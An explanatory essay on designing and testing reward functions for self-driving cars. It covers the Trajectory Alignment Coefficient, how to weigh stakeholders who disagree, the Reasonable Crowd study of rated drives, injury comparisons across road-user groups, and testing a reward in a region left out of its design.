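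### A score for agreement

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, turned the preference-order test into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks several drives, and the score compares that ranking with the reward's. If there are no ties,

score = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

where P is the number of pairs in the same order in both rankings and Q is the number in opposite orders. The score is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement.

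In their driving example, a successful trip scores 10, staying parked scores 0 and a crash scores −50. A gamble with a 90 per cent chance of success and a 10 per cent chance of a crash is worth 4 on average, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, though a person would probably rank it below. The person and the reward agree on the other five pairs, so the score is (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Even with this fairly good score, the car would set out with a one-in-ten chance of crashing because of the one wrong pair, so designers should look at which pairs are wrong as well as at the score.

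The researchers tested whether the score helped 11 practitioners choose between rewards for a simulated agent that has to find food and water. The practitioners picked the better reward 65 per cent of the time without the score and 93 per cent with it. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), Muslimani, Du and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to tune eight weights for a simulated moon lander. Landers trained with rewards tuned without the score touched down on the pad in 20 per cent of attempts, compared with 63 per cent when practitioners had the score. The groups had only five and six people, so the size of this difference is very uncertain.

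Neither experiment had stakeholders who disagreed. In the 2025 experiment, the rankings came from the task's own measure of success, and in the 2026 experiment they came from one of the researchers. The score can help a designer satisfy one person, but someone still has to choose which person.

The 2026 paper also trains rewards to maximise an approximation of the score. A company that did this would need to test the resulting reward against new rankings, because agreement with the rankings used in training would be expected.

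### When stakeholders disagree

A company could calculate a separate score for how well a reward matches each group's ranking. Suppose one reward scores 1 with passengers and 0 with cyclists, while another scores 0.5 with both. Their averages are equal, but the first matches the passengers' ranking perfectly and agrees with the cyclists' no better than chance. Publishing both groups' scores would reveal this difference, although it wouldn't settle how much either group should count.

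Combining the groups' rankings by majority vote may not work either. Suppose a robotaxi can pick up its passenger in the traffic lane, in the cycle lane or just round a blind corner.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Cycle lane | Traffic lane | Round the corner |
| Cyclist | Traffic lane | Round the corner | Cycle lane |
| Driver behind | Round the corner | Cycle lane | Traffic lane |

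Two of the three prefer the cycle lane to the traffic lane, two prefer the traffic lane to the corner, and two prefer the corner to the cycle lane. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it gives each option a number, and the cycle lane's number would have to be both higher and lower than the corner's. The designer has to consider how much each person minds each option and how much each person counts, so the reward function still needs weights.

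People also differ in how much risk they should have to accept. In the 10-kilometre example, the passenger gains 1 from arriving. A pedestrian beside the road gains nothing, so for her the test becomes

0 = p · 0 + (1 − p) · (−100)

The only solution is p = 1, which means no risk is low enough. That can't be the rule for everyone, since it would ban driving, and most pedestrians sometimes benefit from other people's trips. But using the passenger's answer would let the person who gains from the trip decide how much danger others face.

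Knox and colleagues use human crash rates as rough bounds, since American society allows 16-year-olds to drive and forbids drunk driving. These rates count scraped bumpers and pedestrian deaths together. A better test would calculate a separate indifference point for each kind of crash, such as hitting a pedestrian or injuring a passenger, and compare each with a limit the public had a say in.

### The Reasonable Crowd

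Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, collected people's rankings of drives on a larger scale. They simulated 576 drives through 92 traffic scenarios and asked 65 people which of two drives through the same scenario was more reasonable, collecting 40,560 answers about 1,682 pairs. The researchers combined these answers into one preferred drive for each pair, and the typical participant agreed with that preference 84.1 per cent of the time.

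The researchers then tested how well several models could predict the crowd's preferences from how badly each drive broke 14 rules, such as avoiding collisions and staying in lane. Experts wrote one model, a rulebook, without seeing the crowd's answers. The others learned from part of the data and were tested on scenarios left out of training. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each of three models matched the crowd.

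| Model | All pairs | Split of 60 to 40 or closer | More than 90% agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of rule violations | 79.1 | 54.3 | 90.4 |
| Rulebook, with a small learned model for pairs it couldn't rank | 78.4 | 57.4 | 86.8 |
| Random forest, which combines many decision trees | 82.3 | 60.9 | 93.3 |

The weighted sum and the rulebook did about equally well overall, so these data give little reason to prefer weights to priorities. All the models did poorly where people were divided. That is partly unavoidable, because when ten people prefer one drive and eight the other, they hardly have a common preference to predict.

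Overall accuracy can also hide dangerous mistakes. In one pair of drives, the car hits a pedestrian in the first and a vehicle in the second. Of 34 people, 29 preferred the second, but the weighted sum and the random forest both ranked the first higher. The rulebook got this pair right because avoiding pedestrians is its highest priority. In another pair, the car strays slightly onto the wrong side of the road in the first drive and passes far too close to a vehicle in the second. All 14 people preferred the first, but the rulebook ranked it lower because it broke a higher-priority rule.

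Helou and colleagues also limited the crowd to people who had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America. In one pair, the car changed lanes to leave more room for pedestrians who were off the road. None of the 14 people who judged the pair preferred the lane change, though someone walking there with a small child might have. The scenarios included no bicycles, traffic lights or stop signs, and the researchers note that speed and comfort are hard to judge from a simulation. The results are therefore evidence of what experienced North American drivers find reasonable to watch, which may differ from what people outside the car want.

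In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested a newer rulebook on the same data. It matched the crowd on 80.9 per cent of pairs with one fixed order of priority, and on between 85 and 86 per cent when they chose a separate order for each scenario. They take this as confirmation that people's priorities depend on context, but the evidence is weaker than it sounds because they seem to have chosen each order using the same answers they then scored it on. Picking the best of 24 possible orders for each scenario would raise the score even if the differences between scenarios were mostly noise.

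One of Chang and colleagues' examples also has a simpler explanation. When several pedestrians walk up close to the car, the fixed rulebook makes it swerve to give them room. Most people preferred the car to hold its course, so the researchers moved predictability above clearance for that scenario. They also suggest that people may have cared about who caused the closeness. If so, a rule that distinguished the car's approach from a pedestrian's could work in every scenario without changing the order. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) had already made a similar distinction for collisions, ranking those the car causes above those caused by others.

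### Injuries by road-user group

Once a fleet is on the road, its operator can count injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and the people in its cars. It can then compare each count with what human drivers would have caused over the same distance, on the same kinds of road and at the same times of day. Regulators would need such counts to apply Britain's draft principle against disproportionate increases in risk to any group. These figures are invented:

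| Group | Expected with human drivers | With the fleet | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 40 | 10 | −75% |
| Cyclists | 20 | 16 | −20% |
| People in the fleet's cars | 200 | 60 | −70% |

The total falls by two-thirds, but cyclists gain much less than the others. They may not have gained at all, since a fleet exactly as dangerous to them as human drivers would injure 16 or fewer about 22 per cent of the time by chance. Harm can also be hard to detect when counts are small. If the fleet had injured 25 cyclists, that could have been bad luck, because a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would injure 25 or more about one time in six. Over five times the distance, the same injury rate would produce 125 injuries where 100 were expected, and the chance of a fleet as dangerous as human drivers injuring that many or more would be about 1 in 100.

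Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the reward gives cyclists too little weight, because the cause might be that the software detects them late. A car with excellent sensors might also rarely hit anyone even if its reward gave cyclists very little weight.

Knox and colleagues describe a way to look for faults in the reward itself. They take a drive with undesirable behaviour, change it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compare the two scores. If the worse drive scores higher, the reward probably has a loophole.

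After an injury, this comparison should use the risks when the car made its choice, not the outcome. Suppose a reward subtracts 1 point per second and 1 million points for injuring a cyclist, and a car passes a cyclist closely to save 2 seconds and hits her. Any version of the drive without the injury scores far better, so comparing outcomes would make the reward seem fine even if it favoured the close pass. If the pass added a one-in-a-million chance of injury, it lost 1 point on average and gained 2, so the reward favoured it. If the added chance was 5 in a million, the pass lost 5 points on average and gained 2, so the reward favoured waiting. In that case, the fault would lie in the car's predictions or its training, and raising the penalty might only hide it.

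Injury counts also leave out most of what people outside the car put up with. An operator could record how long pedestrians wait, how closely the car passes cyclists and how often other drivers brake for it. If the operator reported these figures by neighbourhood as well as by group, residents could see whether pedestrians waited longer for the car in some districts than in others. The same reward weights might produce different waits in two districts simply because one has more crossings.

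### A region left out of the design

A company could test whether a reward carries over to a new region by leaving one region out of the design. For example, it could develop the reward with people in London, Phoenix and Tokyo, then ask people in Naples, including some who don't drive, to rank pairs of recorded drives through their own streets. The company can compare these rankings with the reward's scores for the same recordings without running its driving policy, so the comparison tests the reward and the measurements it uses.

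If the reward matches the local majority on 82 per cent of pairs in the three design cities and 80 per cent in Naples, the original weights may be good enough for Naples. If it matches only 65 per cent there, the company should first check how much people in Naples agree with each other, because no reward can match a divided city well. If they mostly agree, the company could refit the weights to half of the Naples pairs and test them on the other half. A rise to 81 per cent would suggest that the reward had the right attributes but the wrong weights. If the figure stayed near 65 per cent, the reward would probably be missing something people there care about, or measuring it badly.

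Passing the test in one city is weak evidence that the reward will pass in another, so the company should repeat the test with each city left out in turn. It also must not tune the reward until it passes in Naples, because Naples would then be part of the design and the company would need another city for the test.

Letting the car drive in Naples tests its predictions as well as its reward. But the car might drive smoothly for a month because it met few situations in which people's interests conflicted. The company should therefore test it on recorded drives as well, and choose ones that include hard cases, such as a bus delayed by a merging car or a pedestrian waiting to cross where nobody stops.

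A reward's ranking of drives can match what most people in Naples prefer and still be unfair. If most of them prefer drives that never stop for someone waiting to cross, a reward that ignores waiting pedestrians will still match their rankings. The company should therefore also report how well the reward matches the rankings of people who mostly walk, even if they are a small minority of those it asked.
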